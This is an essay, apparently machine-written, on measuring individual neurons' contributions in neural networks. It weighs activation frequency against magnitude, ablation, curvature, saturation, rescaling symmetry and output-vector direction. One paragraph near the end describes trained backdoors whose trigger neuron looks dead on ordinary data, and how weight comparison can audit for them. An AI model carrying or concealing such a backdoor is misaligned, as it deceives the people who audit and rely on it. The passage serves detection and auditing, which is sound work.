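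Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss, keeps the output vector v shorter than the loss alone would make it, so ablation still has a first-order effect. If the penalty on v is λ/2 times its squared length, training stops when the gradients of the penalty and the loss cancel, which makes the average of g × a equal to −λ times the squared length of v. Ablation therefore raises the loss by an extra λ × length². This extra amount is the same for A and B because it depends on the output vector and not on how the activity is spread over tokens.

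The choice of inputs matters more. Even at a stationary point, g × a averages to zero only over the training distribution. It can be large on individual inputs, where lengthening the output vector would help on some and hurt on others. Inputs that leave a ReLU neuron inactive add nothing to the average, so it is also zero over the active inputs, and the square holds for conditional contribution. But there is no reason to expect a zero average on a slice such as legal text. The effect of a small activation can then be proportional to its size rather than its square, which weakens the case for favouring B.

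In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) built a pruning score on this leftover variation. They observed that g × a tends to average zero after training while its spread doesn't shrink to zero, so they took its absolute value on each example. If the values follow a bell curve, the absolute value averages about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Where the slopes are equally steep for all neurons and inputs, this score is proportional to mean activation size and would rank A and B equally. For small activations, then, how much a neuron moves the loss on a typical input, in either direction, grows linearly with activation size, while the square applies to whether the neuron helps on balance.

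KL divergence does not need any of these assumptions about training. It is zero when ablation changes nothing and can never be negative, so the intact model sits at the bottom of the curve on every input, and the slope there is zero. If ablation shifts the logits by amounts d, then for small shifts

KL ≈ ½ × variance of d

where the variance is over the possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Doubling a small activation doubles the shifts and quadruples the KL divergence. This holds on any slice and for a half-trained model too. The link to the loss runs through the substitution that Theis and colleagues used: when a model's probabilities match the data, the loss and the KL divergence have the same average curvature.

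### Large activations can saturate

Taylor expansions are accurate for small changes, and B's activation of 20 may not be small. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and ablation shifts the logit of one of them. If the shift is 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.00125, as the quadratic formula predicts. If the shift is 1, the divergence is 0.120 and the formula predicts 0.125. If the shift is 10, the divergence is only 4.3 and the formula predicts 12.5, because for large shifts the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the shift.

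The expansion can also underestimate the effect of removing a neuron. Suppose B alone gives the correct token a lead of 10 logits over its only rival. The model is then almost certain, so the slope and curvature of the loss are both close to zero. The expansion predicts that removing B will raise the loss by 0.0027. The true rise is 0.69, about 250 times as much, because removing B returns the model to even odds. An estimate from local slopes is most likely to miss neurons that completely settle a prediction.

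Saturation would overturn B's advantage only if it began below an activation of 2, a tenth of B's actual strength. Suppose the effect grows as a² up to some activation s and stays level after that. B's total is then 50 × s², and A's remains 200 as long as s is at least 0.2. The two totals are equal at s = 2. Above that, B keeps its lead, although the lead shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of s²/4.

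Experiments on language models support both a threshold and saturation. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the residual stream after the first layer from its state for one prompt to its state for another in 50 small steps, and measured how far the final-layer state had moved at each step. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the endings were near-synonyms, the change was close to linear. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and with more training, and almost absent in randomly initialised models. The models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Several other model families showed similar curves, but Gemma was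 a notable exception.

If the model's response to a neuron's activation is flat, then steep, then flat again, activations far below the steep part have no effect, and extra strength far above it adds nothing. The neuron's contribution then depends on how often its activation is large enough to cross the steep part. This is an activation frequency, but the model's response, not the researcher, sets the threshold. A threshold of zero counts all of A's activations, while a threshold of 1 counts only B's.

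These experiments changed the whole residual stream at a single position, which is a bigger and less specific change than removing one neuron. Evidence on individual neurons is more limited. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, estimated effects in Gemma-2-2B by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient. The estimates were good enough to pick out candidate neurons but too high for larger changes, which the post attributes to normalisation and interactions in later layers. Normalisation tends to flatten the effect of larger changes because it limits how much any one vector can dominate.

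### Curvature differs from one input to the next

Replacing "curvature times squared activation" with "squared activation" assumes that the curvature is constant, and nothing in training makes it so. For a choice between two tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to their logit gap is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token. This falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, a factor of about 25.

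Suppose A fires where the model's prediction is still undecided, and B fires where the model already gives its prediction a 99 percent probability for other reasons. B's hundredfold advantage then falls to about fourfold. If that probability is 99.9 percent, A contributes about 2.5 times as much as B. A rare neuron can easily be in B's position. For example, a neuron that fires on the last token of a fixed phrase may fire very strongly and add almost nothing, because other neurons have already made the continuation certain.

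Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, states the missing assumptions for mean ablation. The general formula has a separate slope and curvature for each input, and the best constant to replace a neuron with is an average of its activations, weighted by curvature and adjusted for the slopes. Asiaee gets the ordinary mean as the replacement and the variance as the score only after setting the slope to zero on every input and the curvature to a single positive value. Zero slope on every input is a far stronger condition than a zero average of g × a. A trained language model does not meet it, because the model still makes errors on individual tokens and its slopes there are not zero.

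A defender of magnitude can reply that uneven curvature does harm only if it is systematically related to the activations. If A and B both fire on a mixture of certain and uncertain tokens, the differences average out and the hundredfold ratio remains. The activations alone don't show whether this happens for a given neuron. Multiplying each activation by its gradient, as attribution scores do, adds some information about the input but requires a backward pass through the model.

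### Many weak activations acting together

The comparison so far has been between single neurons, but a model uses its neurons together. The quadratic response is a reason to rank B above A, and it is also a reason to worry about removing many neurons like A.

Suppose 100 copies of neuron A are active on the same token and have the same output vector. Each adds a push of 0.2, so together they add 20, as much as B. Under a quadratic response, removing one copy has an effect of 0.04, and the 100 separate effects add up to 4. Removing all 100 at once has an effect of 20², or 400, which is 100 times that sum and equal to the effect of removing B. With n neurons pushing the same way, the joint effect grows with n², while the sum of the individual effects grows only with n. The contrast is even sharper if the response has a threshold of 1, because a push of 0.2 doesn't cross it and each of the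 100 separate ablations would have no effect.

In the expansion, this joint effect comes from cross terms, one for each pair of neurons:

change in loss ≈ ½ × sum over all i and j of (hᵢⱼ × aᵢ × aⱼ)

Here hᵢⱼ measures how changing neuron i alters the slope for neuron j. The single-neuron formula keeps only the terms in which i and j are the same. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the cross terms, in which i and j differ. In their digit recogniser, the predicted error matched the actual error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30 percent of the total, and then the two diverged. They attributed this to cross terms, which matter more as the number of deletions increases, and to higher-order terms, which matter more as larger weights are deleted. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, criticised the neglect of cross terms and warned that small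 weights can be necessary for low error.

Asiaee measured the cross terms between units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier. In random blocks of 32 units, a ratio measuring how much of the curvature lies in the cross terms averaged 0.849, so treating units as independent was a poor approximation. It also made pruning less accurate. When Asiaee scored all the units once and then removed half of them, the reduced network agreed with the original on 58.4 percent of tests in which both received some internal activations from another image. Recalculating the scores as units were removed raised this to 61.4 percent.

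Two findings suggest that some neurons in a language model push its output in the same direction. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for voyages in general, and for steam engines and other technology of the period. A story about an ordinary steamship might therefore weakly activate several such neurons, each contributing a little to the same expectation. If this conjecture is right, weak activations could carry information that no neuron represents strongly.

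The n² growth requires the pushes to align, however. If 100 pushes of 0.2 are at right angles, their combined length is only 2, and the effect of removing them all is 4, which is the sum of their individual effects. If half point one way and half the opposite way, they cancel and the effect is zero. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and two random vectors in such a space are nearly at right angles, so n² growth requires output vectors that training has aligned.

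The comparison also depends on the type of ablation. If the 100 copies of A fire independently, each on half the tokens, zero ablation of the group gives a mean squared change of 101, compared with 2 for B. Most of this comes from the group's average contribution of 10, which a bias could supply. Mean ablation keeps that average in place, so the mean squared change falls to 1, compared with 1.99 for B. By this measure, the 100 frequent weak neurons matter less than the one rare strong neuron, unless they tend to fire together.

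Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested how pushes in different directions combine. They turned the residual stream at an early layer towards some direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far they could go before the state near the end of the network changed substantially. Small turns had almost no effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Then they turned the stream towards mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent p to the point where the plateau broke:

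(push along direction 1)ᵖ + (push along direction 2)ᵖ = 1

with each push measured as a fraction of what that direction needs by itself. An exponent of 2 means that only the overall length of the push counts, however it is divided. A larger exponent means that a push in a single direction does more than a divided push of the same length.

The median exponent was 2.02 for random directions and 2.30, over 318 pairs, for directions that stood for a concept, such as gender or wealth. The result held in six models. So a push concentrated in one concept direction has more effect than an even mixture of the same length, but the advantage is modest. At an exponent of 2.3, the mixture has to be only about 5 percent longer to break the plateau. The exponent describes only how directions combine, not how steeply the effect grows with size. Removing many aligned neurons can still disrupt a model, because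 pushes in the same direction add up to a single long one.

### The case for frequency

Low frequency keeps a neuron's average contribution low, even if the neuron activates strongly and is indispensable where it does. A model that guesses evenly among 150,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.9. If ablating a neuron turned perfect predictions into even guesses wherever the neuron was active, its conditional contribution would be 11.9, and few neurons could come near that. The average contribution would then be about 0.06 for B, which is active on 0.5 percent of tokens, and 0.00012 for a neuron active on one token in 100,000. The limit isn't exact, because ablation can make a model confidently wrong, which gives a higher loss than even guessing. Whether a low average counts against the neuron depends on the purpose, since someone compressing a model for general use cares about the average,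 while someone studying a rare behaviour cares about the inputs on which it occurs.

A neuron active on most inputs may also contribute in ways that no single input reveals. Molchanov and colleagues note that the first layers of image networks learn filters for edges and simple patterns regardless of the task. An edge detector wouldn't explain why a network recognised a particular bird, but everything later in the network builds on its output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the effect of ablating a unit in the first layer of an image classifier was spread almost evenly over the inputs. In language models, frequently active neurons might play a similar role, such as tracking grammar or keeping the residual stream at a scale that later layers can use.

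Small, frequent contributions are easy to overlook. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by an average of 0.001 on tokens where it is active, but the effect varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average rise is too small to detect on any one token. Over a million active tokens, the standard error of the average falls to 0.00005, a twentieth of the rise. A researcher would miss this dependable contribution by reading the neuron's top examples, but would find it by averaging over enough text.

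Frequency also affects how often neurons can act together. If neurons fire independently, two that fire as often as A are both active on a quarter of all tokens, while two that fire as often as B are both active on one token in 40,000. Rare neurons can still coincide if they respond to the same subject, but frequent neurons overlap even when their subjects are unrelated. Frequent neurons therefore have many more chances to produce joint effects, which ablating one neuron at a time misses.

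Attention can even remove the difference between A and B. An attention head that gives equal weight to the last 200 tokens passes on an average over them. In a typical stretch of that length, A activates 100 times at 0.2 and B activates once at 20, so both average 0.1 per token. For any later layer that reads only this average, the two neurons contribute the same amount on average, though B's contribution varies more from one stretch to the next. The nonlinearity that would have favoured B acts only after the head has averaged B's activation over the whole stretch.

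Neurons that activate often have more opportunities to contribute, but an activation count measures only those opportunities. A neuron can be active on every token even if later layers don't use its output.

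## How frequency misleads when used alone

An activation count gives equal weight to every activation above the threshold. Neuron C has the highest possible frequency, but its output is constant and so carries no information about the text. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of trained language, vision, protein and genomic models, found similar cases in some layers, where certain dimensions take large, nearly constant values on every token. These dimensions are not necessarily MLP neurons, but any unit with that pattern would rank at the top by frequency.

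Information theory shows how little a high count can mean. If an observer knows only whether a neuron is on or off, each token supplies on average

H = −f × log₂(f) − (1 − f) × log₂(1 − f)

bits of information, where f is the activation frequency. This is 1 bit for neuron A (50 percent), 0.045 bits for neuron B (0.5 percent) and zero for neuron C. The on/off pattern is therefore most informative at a frequency of 50 percent, and a neuron that is always on is as uninformative as one that is always off. A neuron that is always on can still carry information in the size of its activation, but a count discards the size.

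*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) presents a method for judging whether a text was in a model's training data. The method records how often each neuron fires on known training texts and on other texts. Some neurons that respond to basic features of words fired often on both, so their frequency did not help to tell the two kinds of text apart. The method therefore relies on neurons that are more likely to fire on training texts than on other texts.

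### Moving the threshold changes the order

Replacing a model's nonlinearity can greatly change how often its neurons are active while its abilities stay much the same. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compared versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model. One used SiLU throughout, while another switched at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative sums during most of its training, then used ReLU for the last 5 percent and at test time. Their average benchmark scores were 0.515 and 0.509. With ReLU at test time, more than 90 percent of activations could be zero, depending on the training settings. The average neuron was then active on fewer than 10 percent of tokens, compared with practically all of them under SiLU.

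The choice of threshold can also change how the neurons rank by frequency. The order is C, A, B only at a threshold of zero. At 0.15, which C never reaches, the order is A, B, C, and at 1 only B is ever active.

Real activations vary in size, so the order usually changes more gradually. In an invented example with two gated neurons, D and E, D's activations follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. E's activations are close to zero on 98 percent of tokens (standard deviation 0.1) and widely spread on the other 2 percent (standard deviation 5).

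| Threshold | D active | E active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 33% |
| 1 | 32% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.1% |

D is active about 19 times as often as E at a threshold of 1, but about a quarter as often at a threshold of 3. The activations alone don't determine which threshold to use.

Setting the activity cutoff at a percentile computed over a whole layer, rather than for each neuron, still fixes the layer's average activation frequency in advance. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes and modifies CATS, a method for skipping neurons. CATS sets a layer's cutoff at a chosen percentile of the sizes of its gate values, Swish(g · x). If the cutoff is the 70th percentile, the average neuron in every layer is active on about 30 percent of tokens. Neurons within a layer can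 still differ in frequency, but average frequency can't distinguish one layer from another. The cutoff also ignores the input sum, which multiplies the gate value to give a gated neuron's activation. With a cutoff of 0.5, a neuron with a gate value of 3.9 and an input sum of 0.01 counts as active, although its activation is only 0.04. If the gate value is 0.2 and the input sum is 20, the activation is 4, but the neuron counts as inactive.

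Another option is to set the threshold by how much ignoring small activations harms the model. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each token, the procedure measures the length of the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream and drops the neurons whose vectors are shorter than a cutoff. The relative error is the length of the dropped vectors' sum divided by the length of the layer's full output. The procedure chooses each layer's cutoff so that this error is the same in every layer, then raises the permitted error until the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) is 1 percent higher, a rise in loss of about 0.01.

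In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this rule counted 61 percent fewer neurons as active than a threshold of zero did. Most of the nonzero activations were so small that removing all of them at once would do the model little harm. This weakens the case for using zero as the threshold even in ReLU models, where it is well defined.

A threshold based on how much damage the model can tolerate still depends on how that damage is measured. When Luo and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by 10 percent, average scores fell by 0.45 points on commonsense tasks and 3.64 points on reading comprehension. Szatkowski and colleagues measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero while keeping 99 percent of a model's performance, and found that it varied substantially between tasks. An activation that is negligible for one task may be needed for another, so a threshold chosen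 on the first task could undercount the neurons that matter for the second.

### The same neuron on different text

A neuron's frequency also depends on the dataset, and even the length of the documents can change it. Voita and colleagues found neurons in the OPT models that respond to a token's position and hardly at all to its content, including some that never fire beyond the first few positions. Suppose a neuron fires at the first ten positions of every document. Its frequency is about 0.5 percent, the same as B's, in documents of 2,048 tokens, the length Voita and colleagues used to study position, but 50 percent, the same as A's, in prompts of 20 tokens.

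In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron's frequency also depends on which tokens are counted. These models divide the neurons of an MLP block into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If an expert receives one token in 32 and one of its neurons is active on 16 percent of those, the neuron's frequency is 16 percent of the tokens it receives but 0.5 percent of all tokens. The choice of tokens affects measures of selectivity too. inneratom-ai reports that expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from the grouping.

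Some methods use this dependence on data deliberately. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which aims to make a model forget chosen material, scores neurons partly by how often they are active on the target dataset. Frequency is a reasonable measure here because the question concerns that dataset. A count on general text measures something else, and general text may lack whole kinds of input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes testing claims about neurons on gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns the model must learn from the prompt.

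### Neurons that never fire

In the extreme case, a neuron has a frequency of zero. This is true of over 70 percent of the neurons in some layers of the largest OPT model. Voita and colleagues looked for such neurons in models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia, Reddit, legal documents, medical abstracts, European Parliament proceedings, mathematics problems and computer code. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them, but the 350-million-parameter model had none. That model applies normalisation after each block instead of before it, which suggests that the number of silent neurons depends on the model's design as well as on the text.

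Many of the neurons that did fire in those early layers detected particular tokens or short phrases. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if a group of one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it fired at least 95 percent of the time that each of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to variants of a single word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. More than 80 percent of token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them, so these neurons help remove the current word from the residual stream while the model predicts the next one.

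An activation count of zero is ambiguous because a token detector whose word does not occur in the sample has the same count as a neuron that no input can activate. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the silent neurons may be completely dead or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens.

If a neuron never fires on N independently sampled tokens, its firing rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. For 20 million tokens, that limit is one token in 6.7 million. A neuron firing at that rate would have fired about 27,000 times on the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training data, so training could have shaped it for a real purpose. The limit is also too low, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A neuron that responds to Basque poetry might fire hundreds of times in one document and never in a million others, so the number and variety of documents matter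 more than the number of tokens. The limit also applies only to text drawn from the same sources as the sample.

There is evidence that many silent neurons really are dead. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on training methods, counted dead neurons in Rnj-1, an open model with 524,288 MLP neurons, on four datasets that covered code, mathematics and natural language. Of the neurons it classed as dead, 99.8 percent were dead on all four. In another open model, Laguna-XS.2, the same group of neurons, roughly 28 percent of the first layer, was dead on every dataset tested. If these neurons specialized in rare subjects, at least some of those silent on prose should have activated on code or mathematics. Some may still respond to something absent from all the datasets. *Aurora* also identified dead neurons with thresholds chosen in its own experiments, so they may not match the neurons that Voita and colleagues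 counted.

A longer sample makes it less likely that a unit that rarely fires will be mistaken for a dead one. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead units over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because counts over a single batch often make this mistake. Where the threshold is above zero, the peak activation is a useful second check. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) recommends considering both frequency and peak activation, since a unit that rarely fires may still reach a high activation.

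### Rare activity can decide a class or a task

A low activation count is most misleading when the few inputs that activate a neuron depend on it, because removing the neuron then harms performance on those inputs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) demonstrated such concentrated damage in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using an AlexNet they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. They ablated one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy over all the test images and for each class.

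One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 equally common classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class lowers it by only 0.14 points. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any single unit changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but removing any one of more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

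Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the damage, since each class had only 200 test images and some would show a drop by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's activations and deleted single directions in the rotated space, which did less damage to the worst-affected class than deleting units did. They also found that deleting the five units that mattered most to a class together lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while deleting random units made a negligible difference.

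The study did not measure how often units fired. Its closest measure was class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on one class with its average on the others. Ablating highly selective units did less damage to overall accuracy than ablating less selective ones, but more damage to the worst-affected class. A unit that fires only for one class out of 365 has a frequency of at most 0.27 percent, so perfect selectivity implies a low frequency. But an imperfectly selective unit may fire weakly on many classes, so the results are only indirect evidence against relying on frequency. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture in an image classifier, where some units were important for most classes, others for particular classes, and others for none.

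Language models also have sets of neurons whose removal mainly affects one kind of fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) deactivated sets of 3,000 neurons associated with a single relation in two Llama 2 models. It chose that size because smaller sets changed too few answers to study, and larger ones also had a large effect on other kinds of facts. Specific damage therefore took thousands of neurons in these models, whereas one unit was enough in AlexNet.

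Predicting rare words is another narrow part of what a language model does. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) mean-ablated neurons in the last MLP layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models, using about 25,000 tokens of web text. They measured each neuron's influence as the average size of the change in loss, separately for rare and common tokens. For rare tokens, about 1 percent of neurons formed a plateau at the top of the influence ranking, well above the trend among the neurons below them. For common tokens, influence declined smoothly with no plateau. An earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), found a plateau of 1.7 percent of neurons in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, while 87.4 percent of neurons had negligible influence on rare tokens. The plateau was absent early in training and grew as training continued.

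Liu and colleagues call the neurons on the plateau "rare-token neurons" because they affect the prediction of rare tokens. The researchers selected these neurons by the effect of ablating them, so a rare-token neuron could fire often. Their score uses the absolute value of each change in loss, so it also includes neurons that make the correct rare token less likely. The experiments show that a small group of neurons can stand out on rare tokens but not on common ones, which make up most of the text in an ordinary average.

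Someone can train a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves normally unless the input contains a particular phrase or pattern. A neuron that responds only to this trigger has a frequency of zero on all data without it, so frequency alone cannot distinguish it from a dead neuron. Collecting more ordinary text does not help, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot deliberately include it in the sample. Comparing weights avoids this problem. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model, and use the differences to build methods for auditing the weights for trained behaviours, including backdoors.

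### What a frequency of zero does establish

In defense of frequency, most of these cases involve a subset of the data or a change of dataset. If we measure average contribution on a fixed set of inputs, a ReLU neuron that never fires on them has no effect under zero or mean ablation, because its activation is always zero and so is its mean.

Unlike most estimates of contribution, this result extends to groups of neurons. Removing every silent neuron in a layer at once leaves all the model's outputs on those inputs unchanged, so there are no joint effects, compensation by later layers or measurement noise to account for. A company that uses a model for one stable task could delete these neurons to save memory without losing accuracy on the inputs it has checked.

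For new inputs from the same source, the guarantee becomes an upper limit on the neuron's average contribution. If the tokens were independent, the highest firing rate consistent with silence on 20 million of them would be one in 6.7 million. At that rate, even a neuron with a conditional contribution of 11.9, the loss from guessing evenly across the vocabulary, would have an average contribution of less than 0.000002. That is about a fiftieth of the change that rounding error caused in Mishra's experiments.

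The argument applies only partly to gated neurons, whose activations below the threshold are small but not zero. Ignoring one of these neurons on one token is harmless, but ignoring all of them can noticeably reduce a model's performance, as it did for reading comprehension in Luo and colleagues' models.

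## How magnitude misleads when used alone

A count of activations above zero ignores their size. This is partly a strength for a ReLU neuron, because multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant rescales its activations without changing the network's output.

### The unit of an activation is arbitrary

Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, constant b and output vector v, and choose any positive number c. Multiply w and b by c and divide v by c. The neuron now adds this to the residual stream:

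max(0, cw · x + cb) × (v / c) = max(0, w · x + b) × v

If a neuron's activation is multiplied by a positive number c on every input and its output vector is divided by c, the neuron adds the same amount as before, so the network computes exactly the same function. Conditional magnitude, mean size, root mean square and peak activation all grow by a factor of c, while the mean square and variance grow by c². The frequency above zero stays the same, because multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change whether it is above zero.

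Neurons A and B show how much this matters. Suppose someone rewrites A with c = 100 and B with c = 1/100.

| Neuron | Activation frequency | Conditional magnitude | Output vector length | Length of the vector it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A, rewritten | 50% | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| B, original | 0.5% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| B, rewritten | 0.5% | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |

The two neurons have swapped magnitudes, but the model still gives the same output on every text. Since each neuron can have its own scaling factor c, rescaling can put the active neurons of a ReLU layer in any order by magnitude without changing the output.

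Gated neurons can be rescaled in a similar way. Their activation, Swish(g · x) × (u · x), is linear in u, so multiplying u by c and dividing v by c doesn't change the function as long as the gate weights g stay the same. Rescaling g does change the function, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, because doubling the input to Swish doesn't double its output. The same is true of GELU, so plain GELU models such as GPT-2 don't have this exact symmetry.

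For a gated neuron, c can also be negative. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the block's output unchanged. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" through negative activations could therefore promote it through positive ones in an equivalent copy of the model. Counting only positive activations, or looking only for the highest one, is risky because it would find the neuron's "John" side in one copy and miss it in the other. Taking absolute values removes the problem with sign but not with scale. Scale also affects frequency, since a larger c lifts more of a gated neuron's activations over any fixed threshold.

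Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that several methods for storing models at lower precision first rescale them, shifting scale from one set of weights or activations to another without changing the function. A compressed copy could therefore have different magnitudes from the original even before rounding. Kim also proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of components by raw gradient size, while the scale factors cancel in products of activation and gradient.

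A defender of magnitude could answer that training does not choose c at random. For a ReLU neuron, the weight decay penalty depends on c as

c² × length(w)² + length(v)² / c²

This sum is smallest when the incoming and outgoing vectors have equal lengths, so a fully trained model with equal penalties on both would have a preferred scale. (For a gated neuron, u takes the place of w.) But this doesn't make raw activations comparable. Suppose two neurons respond to the same direction in the residual stream, but one has incoming and outgoing vectors of length 1 and the other has both of length 3. Without the constant b, the second neuron's activations are three times as large, but the vectors it adds are nine times as long.

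### Multiplying by the length of the output vector

An activation of 20 with an output vector of length 0.05 adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, and so does an activation of 1 with an output vector of length 1. If the two added vectors also point the same way, they are identical and affect later layers in the same way, although one activation is 20 times the other.

The repair follows from the block's formula. A neuron adds av to the stream, and the length of that vector is

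length(av) = |a| × length(v)

Rescaling by c turns |a| × length(v) into |ca| × length(v) / |c|, which is the same number. Every magnitude statistic can be corrected in this way, by multiplying conditional magnitude, mean size and peak activation by the length of v, and the mean square and variance by its square. Applying a threshold to the product also gives a frequency that doesn't depend on c. Luo and colleagues used such a threshold to decide which neurons were active.

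The correction matters when output vectors differ widely in length. *WiSparse* (2026), a method for speeding up language models by skipping small activations, gives an example from an attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One input to the layer's output matrix has a small activation but multiplies one of the longest columns of weights in the matrix. A rule based on activation size would skip that input early. *WINA* (2025) likewise uses both the activations and the weights to choose which activations to keep, aiming to keep the layer's output close to the original.

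The product of a neuron's activation and the length of its output weight vector is the length of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, and this length has no fixed meaning. Most current models normalise the stream before every block and before the final prediction. Multiplying the token embeddings and everything the layers write into the stream by ten would therefore leave such a model's predictions almost unchanged (normalisation includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, so the factor doesn't cancel exactly). It would preserve the ranking of neurons within the model but change comparisons with other models. Within one model, a vector of length 1 is a tenth of the stream's length if the stream has length 10, but a hundredth if it has length 100, so comparing neurons in different layers or on different tokens requires dividing by the stream's length at that point.

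### What later layers read

The product also leaves out direction. A later neuron reads the stream by multiplying it with its own input weights, r. Before normalisation, the earlier neuron changes that sum by

a × (r · v) = a × length(v) × length(r) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the output vector and the reading weights. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. If r has length 1, a neuron that adds a vector of length 20 in a random direction therefore changes the sum by about 0.3. One that adds a vector of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, changes it by 0.5.

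Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two units that both activated on text related to "green" but fed different parts of a model. The units belonged to a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Both seemed, from their strongest examples, to represent the colour. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass in one word, suppressing one unit changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second unit mostly fed units that write colour codes for web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this unit changed the answer to the code for blue.

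The researchers then put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and they asked another language model, Opus 4.7, to pick it out. They scored the position of the right unit from 0 (ranked first) to 1 (ranked last), so random guessing would average 0.5. Opus 4.7 scored 0.457 when it saw only the inputs that activate each unit most, barely better than chance. Adding a list of the later units that each candidate feeds improved the score to 0.381. The test was small, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, but the first score suggests that a unit's effect is hard to infer from the inputs that activate it most.

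Some neurons write large vectors that have little direct effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such group, "entropy neurons", whose output vectors are unusually long. The output layer of GPT-2 small turns a stream of 768 numbers into logits for 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed its weight matrix into independent directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The strength dropped sharply to almost zero in about the last dozen directions, and the entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into those.

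Entropy neurons affect the model's confidence in its prediction through the final normalisation. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and favours one of two tokens by 4 logits, which gives that token a probability of 0.982. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits. The total length rises to 14.1, so normalisation divides by a larger number and multiplies the components that do affect the logits by 0.71. The token's lead falls to 2.8 logits and its probability to 0.944. A vector of the same length pointing directly against the stream would have eliminated the preference.

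To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons in the last layer on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the average size of the change in loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the results differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the divisor fixed. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

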